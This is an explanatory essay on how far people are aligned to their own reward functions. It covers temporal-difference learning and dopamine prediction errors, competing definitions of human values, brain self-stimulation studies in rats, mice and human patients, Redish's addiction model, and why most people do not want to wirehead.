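# How well people are aligned to their own reward functions: wireheading, cognitive biases and optimisation against human preferences

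## What is a person's reward function, and what would it mean to be aligned to it?

Human and animal brains contain circuits that mark certain events as rewarding, such as food for a hungry animal, warmth for a cold one, or perhaps a word of praise for a person. These circuits also train behaviour by making whatever led up to the rewarding event more likely to happen again. Computer scientists build learning programs on the same principle, called reinforcement learning, and neuroscientists have borrowed their vocabulary. A *reward function* is the process, in a brain or a program, that assigns a number to events as they happen and so drives learning. People are aligned to their own reward functions to the extent that what they want, do and think worth doing follows that process.

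Psychologists and philosophers asked versions of this question long before AI safety researchers, who took it up for two reasons. First, people are a well-studied example of an intelligent agent that learns partly from reward, so how their eventual goals relate to their reward functions is weak evidence, from a single species, about how an artificial learner's goals might turn out. Second, some proposals for safe AI have a machine learn what people value and then pursue it, which is hard to specify while nobody can say which thing inside a person the machine should learn.

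### A dieter and a sweet drink

Take a woman on a diet who passes a vending machine every afternoon and, most days, buys a can of something sweet and fizzy.

When the sweetness reaches her tongue, her reward function puts out a number for that moment. This output is the *reward signal*. It might be high for the first mouthful and lower for the last, and lower still if she had already drunk two cans. (The single number is an idealisation, and a disputed one.)

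Her *value function* is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state or a plan. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, says that a state has high value if a person can reliably get from it to states with high reward. The unopened can therefore has high value before any sugar arrives, even though it gives no reward itself. The last swallow gives some reward, but it has almost no value because nothing comes after it.

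Her actual behaviour, pressing the button or walking on, usually matches the value function. But she might press the button out of habit while thinking about a meeting, or walk on only because a colleague is watching.

She also has *endorsed values*, the desires she wants, on reflection, to have and to act on. She would rather the can did not tempt her. Sotala borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of an addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it.

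These can all agree, and they probably do for a thirsty hiker who isn't on a diet. But suppose the manufacturer switches to a recipe that the dieter finds bitter. Her reward signal drops at the first sip. Her value function takes a few cans to adjust, her habit may take longer, and her endorsed values never favoured the drink.

### How reward trains value

The value function gets its content from surprise. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the idea from early experiments on conditioning in animals to the learning rule that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, temporal difference learning. At each step the learner computes a *reward prediction error*:

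error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the value of the state the learner is leaving, V(next) is the value of the state she is entering, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The error is the reward received plus the value now expected, minus the value expected before. The learner then adjusts V(now) by a fraction α of the error.

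Say the dieter has never tried this brand, the drink gives a reward of 10, nothing worth mentioning follows it, and α is one half. Her estimate of what a can in the hand is worth then goes like this:

| Can | Value before the drink | Error at the drink | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 9.38 |
| 10 | 9.98 | 0.02 | 9.99 |

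By the tenth can the drink is as sweet as ever and teaches her almost nothing.

Value also spreads backwards to earlier states. If γ is 0.9 and the machine reliably comes one step before the can, the machine ends up worth about 9, and the corridor that leads to the machine about 8.1. Sotala thinks fear spreads in the same way, so that a person who avoids the zoo because of the snakes may come to dread any occasion when someone might suggest going there.

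Suppose a colleague puts a can on her desk without warning. She has had no reward yet and was expecting none, so the error when she sees the can is 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. When she drinks, the error is 10 − 10 = 0. If the can is empty, the error is 0 − 10 = −10. The formula therefore predicts a jump at an unexpected sign of reward, no change at an expected reward, and a drop when an expected reward fails to come.

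In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described this pattern in macaque midbrain neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine. Dudhabhate and Costa report that 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons recorded in those experiments behaved this way. The timing of the firing also fits this pattern. According to the review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, when a reward is late, firing dips at the moment it was due and bursts when it arrives. The dips cover a narrower range than the bursts because a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero.

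Recordings like these show only that dopamine correlates with prediction errors. To show that the errors cause learning, experimenters needed a situation in which cue and reward occur together and learning still fails. Leon Kamin had found such a situation, now called *blocking*, in rats in the 1960s. Once one cue fully predicts a reward, the animal learns almost nothing about a second cue that appears alongside it.

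A new cue gains little value when an existing cue already predicts the reward. Suppose that after the dieter's tenth can, the machine starts to play a jingle whenever it delivers one. The can already predicts a reward of 9.99, the jingle predicts 0, and the drink delivers 10, so the error is 0.01. Half of that goes to the jingle, which ends up worth 0.005. If someone had met the can and the jingle together from the start, the error on the first day would have been 10, and the jingle would have ended up worth 5.

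Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used blocking to test whether dopamine prediction errors cause learning. They first taught rats that a sound meant sugar water, then added a light to the sound. When they later presented the light alone, these rats went to the reward port less than rats for which the sound was new when the light was added, because already knowing the sound had blocked learning about the light. In other rats, they used optogenetics, which switches on genetically modified neurons with laser light, to activate dopamine neurons for one second as the expected sugar water arrived, in effect creating an artificial prediction error. These rats did learn about the light. On the first test trial they responded to it more than rats without the modification, and more than modified rats that received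 the same stimulation between trials, though the difference averaged over all three test trials just missed statistical significance. Stimulation might simply have made the sugar water better, but stimulating the rats while they drank one of two equally liked flavours did not make them prefer that flavour.

That is good evidence that a dopamine burst can stand in for a prediction error. It is less direct evidence that the burst causes downstream neurons to store a value. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) points out that most experiments that switch on dopamine neurons have measured behaviour and have not looked for values in the neurons downstream.

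### Two gaps, and the one that matters

People who say that humans are "misaligned" often have evolution in mind. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but no animal can observe its lifetime reproductive success while deciding what to eat. Sotala draws on a formal treatment by Satinder Singh and colleagues, in which the best reward function is the one that gives agents the highest average fitness across the environments they might face. Such a function need not resemble fitness. In one of their simulations, agents could do nothing useful for the first half of their lives, and the best reward function rewarded them for practising simple skills, something like play. A reward function can also stop serving fitness when the environment changes. Sweetness was once a fair sign of energy-rich food, but an artificially sweetened diet drink tastes sweet and supplies hardly any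 energy. In so far as taste alone drives the reward function, it now rewards something that does little for survival or reproduction.

The drinker's value function was accurate in that story, because she expected a reward and got one. The gap is between evolution's criterion and her reward function, so she could be perfectly aligned to her reward function while drinking things that don't serve evolution's criterion. Alignment to one's own reward function concerns a different gap, between the reward function and what a person comes to want.

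For this gap there is an exact notion of alignment. A value function is correct for a given reward function and a given world if, in every state,

V(now) = the average of r + γV(next).

The prediction errors then average out to zero everywhere, which means that value correctly predicts the long-run total of the reward that follows. Value is still different from reward, which scores a single moment.

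The definition is weaker than it looks. It takes her behaviour as given, so a person stuck in a dreary routine can predict her meagre rewards perfectly and count as aligned. A stronger version requires V to be the best total that any course of action could achieve:

V(now) = the maximum, over available actions, of the average of r + γV(next).

Under the stronger version, failing to find a better life is an error too. Both versions also take γ as given, so it isn't an error under either if the dieter's brain heavily discounts next year's health. Learning from experience corrects value estimates only for the states a person visits. Someone who has never tried *wireheading* (triggering the reward signal directly instead of bringing about the events it normally marks) may give it a low value and never find out how much reward it would bring.

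More loosely, "aligned to the reward function" can mean that a person's choices in fact bring her a lot of reward, whatever her estimates were. It can also mean that she cares about reward itself and would take it by any route, or that she approves, on reflection, of what her reward function rewards. The dieter's case shows why it is useful to distinguish these meanings. By the formal definition, nothing has gone wrong if she knows exactly how good the drink will be, buys it, enjoys it as much as she expected, and wishes she hadn't bought it.

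### Which of these are her values?

A machine built to serve "human values" would have to pick something out of all this, and the candidates give the dieter different afternoons.

The most inclusive definition counts everything that a person desires. If someone wants a drink and also wants to stop wanting it, this definition includes both desires but gives no way to rank them. Economists instead infer a preference ordering from a person's choices and, if the ordering is consistent, a utility function. Sotala thinks this is inadequate, and his best example is an experiment in which small children are shown one tray with five treats and another with two, and told that they will get the tray they do *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five even though they understand the rule. Someone who inferred their preferences from these choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

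His second complaint is that a bare list of preferences is no help when the world changes. American law once held that a landowner owned the air above his land without limit. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. To see why that was a sensible revision rather than a betrayal of landowners, one has to know the purpose of the old rule, which a preference ordering does not record.

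The definition closest to ordinary speech counts only what a person endorses on reflection. Under this definition, the dieter's reward function favours the glass of water. The definition doesn't specify how much reflection is needed, with what information, or what to do if a person reflects twice and reaches different answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an ambitious version of this approach, based on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

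Sotala proposes that human values are the brain's value function. The brain forms concepts that group together situations in which it has received reward, and each concept acquires a good or bad feeling that represents its value. People then care about the concepts for their own sake. Part of his evidence is that these feelings change with bodily state, as an estimate of future reward should. Rats dislike very salty water, but when deprived of salt they want it, even before tasting it in that state and finding that they now like it.

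This framework has the merit of tying values to something a scientist could look for, but it has two weaknesses. First, *wanting* (the pull toward a thing) and *liking* (the pleasure it gives) come from partly separate brain systems, so Sotala has to choose between them. He chooses liking, based on what he admits is an intuition that people don't care about compulsions without pleasure. Second, he concedes that the framework does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, as the dieter does.

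The other weakness is in the reinforcement learning. Sotala says that some values survive even when the original source of reward disappears, but in the simple model above they should not. If a concept stops leading to reward, the prediction errors become negative and its value fades, as it would for a brand of drink that turned bitter. So if a value persists for decades without its original reward, either the person never tests it or it has itself become a source of reward. In the second case, the person's values have changed her reward function, so being aligned to it no longer means being aligned to something fixed.

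### Is there one reward function?

Some researchers doubt that the brain contains anything so tidy as a single process that turns events into a single number.

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) describe a "reward paradox" in applying reinforcement learning to people. A program that learns a video game receives its score through a special channel, but people have no equivalent outside source of reward. The taste of an apple arrives through the ordinary senses, and the brain has to work out what it is worth. Juechems and Summerfield accept that evolution wired in this conversion for basic drives such as hunger. They find that explanation less convincing for a committed vegetarian's disgust at a hamburger, or for someone feeling sick with nerves before an exam.

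Their alternative gives a person several *setpoints*, or desired levels, and defines reward as the reduction in her distance from them. Suppose she is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water. By Pythagoras, she is 5 units from her setpoints. One unit of water cuts the distance to 4.24, a reward of 0.76, while one unit of food cuts it to 4.47, a reward of 0.53, so she drinks. Once her thirst has gone, another unit of water takes her past the setpoint and increases the distance from 3 to 3.16, a reward of −0.16.

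This still produces a number at each moment, so it is a reward function by the definition given at the start, but it takes the person's internal state as an input. The bolder part of the proposal is that people acquire new setpoints for things like physical health, financial stability and moral worth. If that is right, the dieter's resolution is among the things her reward function measures, and walking past the machine can be rewarding in itself. But this is an opinion article, and its extension of the idea from thirst to moral worth is a suggestion with far less evidence than the work on hunger and thirst.

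Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, instead reject the idea that the brain routinely assigns each option a value in a common currency and then compares the values. By "value" they mean the worth of a single item (the r of the formula), not the long-run estimate V, and they don't dispute prediction errors. They argue that an agent can use those errors to learn *what to do* without storing what each option is worth. For example, a learner offered four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice may finish with action strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It behaves well, but nobody could work out from those strengths that the second action is better than the first or that the last two are equal.

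In an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people seemed to learn which options to pick or avoid rather than how much each was worth. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. When they then had to choose between the worse option of the winning pair and the better option of the losing pair, they tended to take the one from the losing pair. Anyone who had stored the worth of each option would have done the opposite, but the choice makes sense if participants had stored only "pick this one" and "avoid that one".

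There is also evidence for a common currency. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), a review that itself questions the idea, describes work in which activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked the rate at which people would trade money against looking at attractive faces. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* argues that the values encoded there affect choices rather than just correlating with them. Hayden and Niv respond to the correlational studies that anything that influences choice will correlate with value. They want a stricter test of whether neurons respond to two offers of 0.05 ml of juice as they do to one offer of 0.10 ml. To their knowledge, nobody had run it when they wrote. It seems fair to conclude that people *can* compare unlike things on one scale, but that how often they do is unknown.

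Dopamine has turned out to signal more than the reward prediction errors that the 1997 result suggested. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, with no reward at stake, as well as errors in predicting reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right according to the pitch of a sound. In the ventral striatum, deep in the forebrain, dopamine tracked reward as usual. Further back, in the tail of the striatum, it tracked the animal's movements. This movement signal shrank as each movement became the predictable response to its sound, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the sound. It did not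 change significantly when a reward was larger or smaller than expected. When the experimenters stimulated dopamine release in the tail, the mice became more likely to repeat whatever they had been doing.

Dudhabhate and Costa regard findings of learning without reward as the strongest challenge to the standard account, which they expect the field to revise heavily or drop. Costa, who led the rat study, is a party to the dispute. Other findings still support a role for reward. Wolff and Saunders (2024), in *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, conclude that dopamine has some value as a reinforcer by itself, but that much of its effect depends on the cues around it. Greenstreet and colleagues find that their movement signal cannot support reward-guided learning alone, and that it consolidates what was already learned from the reward signal.

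If people work like those mice, the dieter may reach for the button partly because they did so yesterday. Recalculating what the drink is worth, or sincerely changing their mind about sugar, would not stop them straight away.

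## What happens when animals and people can trigger the reward signal directly?

The dieter has to swallow something sweet before her reward function responds. Since the 1950s, experimenters have let rats, mice, monkeys and a few people switch on parts of the reward system directly, usually by pressing a lever or a button.

### Rats at the pedal

James Olds found the effect while testing a rat with a wire in its brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he was pressing a hand-held button to give it quarter-second pulses of current when he noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last pulse. He and Peter Milner then let rats deliver the pulses themselves, and published the result as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

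*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed the pedal in later experiments. When the pedal delivered no current, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered current to a rewarding spot, the rat pressed it at least 200 times in the first hour. The rate depended heavily on where the electrode ended. It was about 200 presses an hour near the front of the forebrain, often around 5,000 at the back of the hypothalamus, and as high as 7,000 (almost two a second) at one site in the midbrain. Rewarding sites are fairly common. In an early survey with 76 electrodes spread roughly at random through the midbrain and forebrain, 36 made rats come back for more, 11 made them avoid the pedal, and 29 did neither.

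To test whether the rats were pressing only out of a compulsion brought on by the small box, Olds had hungry rats run a maze with the pedal at the far end. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. They had not yet received any current on those mornings, so they were running faster because of what they had learned on previous days. In reinforcement learning terms, the start of the maze had acquired value.

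He also measured how much pain the rats would accept to stimulate themselves. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one pedal, but then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. Well-fed rats crossed despite far more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept for a meal.

Whether the rats ever had enough stimulation depended on where in the brain the wire was. One rat with a wire in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Rats with wires in the forebrain slowed down. One of them pressed 1,000 times when it had an hour a day, and no more than that when it had the full 24 hours.

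Rats did not always take as much stimulation as they could get. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a pair of levers that delivered the same pulse, except that one lever also raised the current slightly for next time and the other lowered it. Both rats switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range for hours. They may have been avoiding an unpleasant effect of stronger current rather than moderating their reward. Olds found that in the middle of the hypothalamus a stronger current sometimes reduced pressing, apparently because it spread to nearby cells whose stimulation is punishing.

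The pedal experiments also contradicted the view, held by many psychologists at the time, that reward is the reduction of a drive such as hunger. Olds pointed out that his rats were working to increase excitation in their brains. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a review, describes similar evidence from rats that could pump nutrients straight into their own stomachs. In some studies they didn't press for the nutrients alone, but they learned to press when a sip of saccharin came with them. These results are hard to reconcile with Juechems and Summerfield's proposal that reward is a reduction in distance from a setpoint, because the nutrients reduced that distance but were barely rewarding, and the current was intensely rewarding without reducing it at all. The proposal could still hold if the brain only estimates the distance, partly from taste, and the current corrupts the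 estimate. This is probably right, but it means that the setpoint offers no protection against wireheading.

### Did rats press until they died?

*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) reports that rats with constant access to brain stimulation may press the lever for 24 hours or more, until they drop from exhaustion. Another review, *Dopamine and Beyond*, adds that they pursue stimulation in preference to food and water. There is therefore good support for something close to the popular version of this research, in which the rat presses until it dies. Olds's rat, however, woke up and resumed pressing.

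The claim that rats starve themselves comes from experiments that made them choose between food and stimulation. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied food-deprived rats that had to press a bar to eat while rewarding stimulation was also available. In self-starvation experiments of this kind, food and stimulation are available together for only a limited time each day, so time at the stimulation lever is lost feeding time, and a rat that puts off eating for an hour gets no food that day.

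The results are different when rats have unlimited time. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, left one rat with a working lever for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, day and night, for a total of roughly 840,000. It was still pressing when the experimenters ended the test, and they saw no sign that it would have stopped. A rat can't survive 20 days without water, so it must have taken breaks to drink, and presumably to eat and sleep.

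More recently, *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* claimed to refute the starvation story. Rats received continuous stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle (a thick tract of nerve fibres that includes the best sites for self-stimulation) for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks and then gained weight. The experiment shows that stimulation doesn't by itself ruin a rat's appetite, but because the rats had no lever, it didn't test whether they would give up stimulation in order to eat.

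The evidence supports a narrower claim than the popular one: rats will starve for stimulation when it and food are both available only during the same short period. The one rat that had a stimulation lever for three weeks survived.

### Mice that switch on their own dopamine neurons

An electrode excites whatever is near its tip. In rats, the medial forebrain bundle has at least 50 components, and Pallikaras and Shizgal argue that current there mainly excites fibres that don't release dopamine. Optogenetics removed this uncertainty about which neurons are stimulated. In these experiments, mice press a lever for a flash of laser light that activates dopamine neurons and little else.

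In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) let mice press a lever for bursts of light that stimulated their dopamine neurons, up to 80 in a two-hour session, every day for 12 days. All of the mice learned to press, and soon they were earning all 80 bursts within the first hour. Injecting cocaine beforehand cut the number of stimulations in 45 minutes from about 85 to about 30 at the highest dose, which suggests that the drug and the light work on the same circuits. After a month without the light, other mice still pressed the lever eagerly, even though it now only lit a cue lamp.

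Pascoli and colleagues then tested for compulsion. For four sessions, every third burst of light came with a half-second shock to the feet. Separate groups of mice went through the same procedure with cocaine or sugar water as the reward. The researchers counted a mouse as resistant if its intake fell by less than 20 per cent, and as sensitive if it fell by more than 80 per cent.

| Reward | Mice | Resistant | Sensitive | In between |
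|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on dopamine neurons | 34 | 23 (68%) | 10 | 1 |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 (23%) | 16 | 1 |
| Sugar water | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

The sugar row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pascoli and colleagues had set the shock at a level that stops mice from working for sugar, and these mice had as much ordinary food as they liked. The row shows how strong the shock was. The comparison between light and cocaine is stronger evidence.

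The resistant mice became more impatient during training than the mice that stopped, pressing uselessly in the five seconds between earning the light and getting it. Pain sensitivity doesn't explain why some mice stopped, since both groups were equally quick to pull their tails out of hot water. The resistant mice also didn't clearly want the light more. When each burst took more and more presses to earn, the two groups gave up at about the same point.

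In the brain, the clearest difference was in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. Neurons there were more excitable in resistant mice, and not in mice that had received matching shocks without any choice in the matter. When Pascoli and colleagues used a drug to quieten this region in 16 new mice, only 5 resisted the shocks. Without the drug, 14 of the same 16 did. (The drug always came first, so extra practice could explain some of that rise, but 5 of 16 is also well below the 68 per cent of the original group.)

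A follow-up study, *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (Pascoli, 2018), reports that connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum, a region involved in selecting actions, were lastingly stronger in the mice that persevered. Artificially strengthening these connections in mice that had quit made them press compulsively, and weakening them in mice that had persevered reduced compulsive pressing.

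Another laboratory has since found a second place in the brain where intervening changes how many mice are resistant. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure to study the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps animals detect and react to threats. It responded less to shocks in the resistant mice. When the experimenters reduced its activity in one group of 20 mice, the number that were resistant rose from 6 to 16. Increasing its activity in another group of 24 lowered the number from 12 to 7. A drop of five mice is weak evidence, although the resistant mice also took significantly less light after the increase.

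The starting figures of 30 and 50 per cent are both well under Pascoli's 68 per cent. They aren't strictly comparable, because Yang and colleagues sorted the mice with a clustering program instead of fixed cut-offs, but even so, no single figure is a safe estimate of how many mice persist despite shocks. Both laboratories found that resistant and sensitive mice gave up at about the same point as the number of responses needed to earn the light rose. But in Yang's experiment the resistant mice had earned more light than the sensitive ones during training, before any shocks. Yang and colleagues suggest that this reflects a stronger habit rather than a stronger desire. If so, the two groups differ in how habitual their responding is as well as in how they weigh the shock against the light.

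### The human cases

Bursten and Delgado (1958), in *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey*, extended the work to primates. Pallikaras and Shizgal pass on an unpublished story of macaques that gripped their control so hard that the experimenter couldn't get it back until a mechanic on the air-force base rigged up a landing-gear motor to retract it.

The first well-known human reports came from Robert Heath, an American psychiatrist. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two of his patients, who could stimulate several regions of their own brains and told him what it felt like. Its main conclusion, which people usually forget, is that patients would stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

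Heath's later work is notorious. *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*, an article on the blog Mind Hacks, describes how in 1972 he implanted electrodes in the brain of B-19, a 24-year-old gay man who had been repeatedly hospitalised for suicidal depression. The implant had a non-sexual purpose, but Heath used it to test whether pleasurable stimulation would lead the man to have sex with a female prostitute, and reported that it did. The man had consented, but it is doubtful how freely a suicidal patient can consent to an experiment by the doctor treating him, and the experiment tried to change his homosexuality, which was not an illness. A patient who depends on his doctor and knows which result the doctor hopes for is also an unreliable source on what the stimulation feels like.

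*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a more informative case from ordinary medicine. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode implanted in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. She could control its strength with a dial, and she began to keep it at three quarters of the maximum, with short bursts at full power.

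According to the report, as quoted by Mind Hacks, when her use was at its worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more out of it. She kept using it despite several episodes of racing heartbeat. At times she begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. Over the last two years of the report, her compulsive use was accompanied by attacks of anxiety, a sense of detachment from herself and almost complete inactivity.

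Mind Hacks mentions a milder case, in which a man with Parkinson's disease discovered in or shortly before 2005 that switching his implant off and on gave him a morphine-like feeling, and grew fond of doing it.

### Wanting without liking

The rats, the mice and the woman with the dial may not have been in bliss. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued for decades that wanting (the pull) is distinct from liking (the pleasure). In their account, dopamine mostly produces the wanting. Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals, drew a similar line. As Pallikaras and Shizgal describe his view, self-stimulation excites a system for seeking and eagerly anticipating rewards, while enjoyment depends on different circuits.

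Depression gives some evidence that liking and wanting can separate in people. Pallikaras and Shizgal note that depressed patients do not reliably rate sugar solutions as less pleasant than other people do, yet they are less willing to exert themselves for rewards. Their liking, at least for sweet tastes, seems intact while their wanting is weak. Compulsive self-stimulation might be the reverse, with strong wanting and weak liking.

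Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, tried to test this in mice. The mice pressed a lever to shine light on a group of dopamine neurons next to the one that Pascoli studied. They pressed just as often in a second hour straight after the first. Rossi and colleagues then let the light stay on for as long as a mouse held the lever down. If the stimulation felt good from moment to moment, the mice should have learned to hold on. But over six days they held the lever for less time, while pressing as often as before.

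The design is clever, but the experiment used only four mice, and Rossi and colleagues concede that pleasure that came after a delay, or when dopamine dropped, could explain the result. Mice might also find it hard to learn to hold a lever, whatever they feel. The result is evidence against the simplest account, that dopamine is pleasure and more of it is better, but it doesn't establish that the mice felt no pleasure.

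Two other observations suggest that the pull comes partly from a temporary state created by recent stimulation. When the light stopped working, Rossi's mice gave up almost at once, whereas animals that have been working for food taper off gradually. Pallikaras and Shizgal describe thirsty rats that received free stimulation before choosing between a maze arm that led to more stimulation and one that led to water. They chose stimulation immediately afterwards but water after a long delay. Such a state can't be the whole explanation, since Olds's rats ran for their first stimulation of the day without being given any beforehand, and Pascoli's mice went back to the lever after a month.

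The difference between wanting and liking helps explain Heath's two patients. If pressing follows wanting, a person can press at a high rate and truthfully say that it isn't for pleasure. Portenoy's patient felt pleasure, at least in the beginning, but she also felt a compulsion, and when she begged for limits she had a considered wish to be rid of it. Sotala identifies human values with liking, and by that definition, whether she was getting what she valued in the anxious final years depends on how much she still liked the stimulation. She was getting what she valued if values are defined by wanting, but not if they are defined by what she endorsed, except perhaps during the periods when she was demanding the device back.

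### A drug as an error that learning cannot cancel

Stimulating dopamine neurons with a laser produces something closer to an artificial prediction error than to a reward. These errors normally fade as the learner comes to expect the reward. What happens if something keeps producing them?

David Redish proposed in 2004 that addictive drugs do exactly this. In his model the drug adds an amount D to the prediction error, and the error can never fall below D however high the learner's expectations are:

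error = the larger of r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, and D.

Suppose a drug has a reward of 10, like the dieter's drink, nothing of note follows it, and D is 2. The learner again corrects her estimate by half of each error.

| Use | Value before | Error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 2 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 2 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 16.5 | 2 | 17.5 |
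| 100 | 106.5 | 2 | 107.5 |

The value of the soft drink levelled off at 10, but the value of the drug keeps rising by 1 with every use because of the floor. If the drug only added 2 to the error, its value would stop at 12, and it would be no different from a slightly better drink. With the floor, a penalty of 12 would deter the user after the fourth dose, when the drug is worth 11.5, but not after the tenth.

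In this model, the user's value function is badly wrong because she expects far more reward than she gets and never learns from the disappointment. Formally, a person is aligned to her reward function when her value function correctly predicts future reward. The user is therefore misaligned to her own reward function, even though the drug acts on the mechanism that is supposed to align her.

Blocking occurs when an animal fails to learn about a new cue because an old one already predicts the reward. The model makes the testable prediction that blocking should fail with a drug that always produces an error of at least 2. Every time a jingle accompanied the dose, the jingle would gain at least 1 in value, however well the user could already predict the dose.

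Blocking fails with direct stimulation, as Steinberg and colleagues showed in rats. But when Leigh Panlilio and colleagues ran the blocking test with cocaine in 2007, the rats showed blocking, much as they would with food. At least under those conditions, cocaine behaved like a reward that the animals could learn to expect.

The shock experiments are also hard to reconcile with unlimited growth in value. In the model, everyone who takes enough of the drug eventually keeps taking it despite punishment, and those who persist are the ones who value it most. Yet 10 of Pascoli's 34 mice stopped when shocked, though they had trained for the same 12 days as the rest and had been willing to work about as hard for the light. Perhaps all of them would have persisted after a year of training. Redish's error term may describe part of what a laser does to a dopamine neuron, but as a theory of why some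 drug users become addicted and others don't, it leaves out differences in how they respond to harmful consequences.

### How common is capture?

Nearly all animals learn to press. All of Pascoli's mice did, as did all eight mice that Rossi and colleagues had made sensitive to the light. But animals also learn to press for sugar. It is more worrying when an animal keeps pressing even though it loses something it cares about by doing so, and this happens much less consistently.

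Pascoli and colleagues cite estimates that about a fifth of human cocaine users are vulnerable to addiction, and that roughly one in five rodents that learn to take cocaine come to meet the criteria for it. Their own figure of 23 per cent is close to these estimates. They suggest that the figure for light was higher because light stimulates dopamine neurons directly, which may be "much more addictive than any drug". The lower rates in the 2026 experiments make this less certain, and so does the length of the test. Four sessions of an hour or less, with a mild shock, can't show whether a mouse would neglect the rest of its life as Portenoy's patient did.

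How animals respond also depends on what else they can do. Most of the animals in the famous experiments had no good alternative, since a rat in a bare box can do little except press the lever. When Magalie Lenoir and colleagues offered rats a choice between cocaine and sweetened water in 2007, most chose the water. Marco Venniro and colleagues reported in 2018 that rats with a history of taking heroin or methamphetamine usually chose to open a door to another rat over taking the drug. Even with brain stimulation, some rats given a free choice between it and sugar pellets have shown no preference or have chosen the pellets.

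Nobody knows what share of people with direct access to the signal would use it compulsively. Doctors publish cases like Portenoy's because they are unusual, and nobody has counted the patients who noticed a pleasant side effect but didn't pursue it. Patients who receive stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle for depression can't provide the figure either, since their current usually runs continuously and they don't have to do anything to get it. If a device that people controlled themselves led to compulsive use at the same rate as cocaine, about one owner in five would use it compulsively, compared with two in three at the rate found in Pascoli's mice.

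## Why do most people not want to wirehead?

Most people who hear about the electrodes do not want one. This is surprising on a common reading of reinforcement learning. The standard textbook defines the subject as learning how to act to maximise a numerical reward signal. If people learn this way, an electrode in the right place would seem to give them what they have been learning to get since birth.

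### What reward does to a learner

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this reading confuses what trains an agent with what the agent wants. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he describes someone who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite sets off a reward signal. Her brain then works out which recent thoughts and decisions led to the bite, and makes them more likely in similar situations. Researchers call this *credit assignment*. Before the bite, she was probably thinking that seeing her friends would be fun, that the shop was close by and, a little later, that the slice was near enough to bite. She was probably not thinking about reward. So the meal strengthens her interest in her friends and that shop, but barely changes her attitude to her own reward signal.

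If she had gone in thinking that pizza would activate her reward circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, making her slightly more like someone who wants reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this happens and that some people care about reward. He expects it to remain a minor motive, because the most direct way to strengthen it is to already be acting on it.

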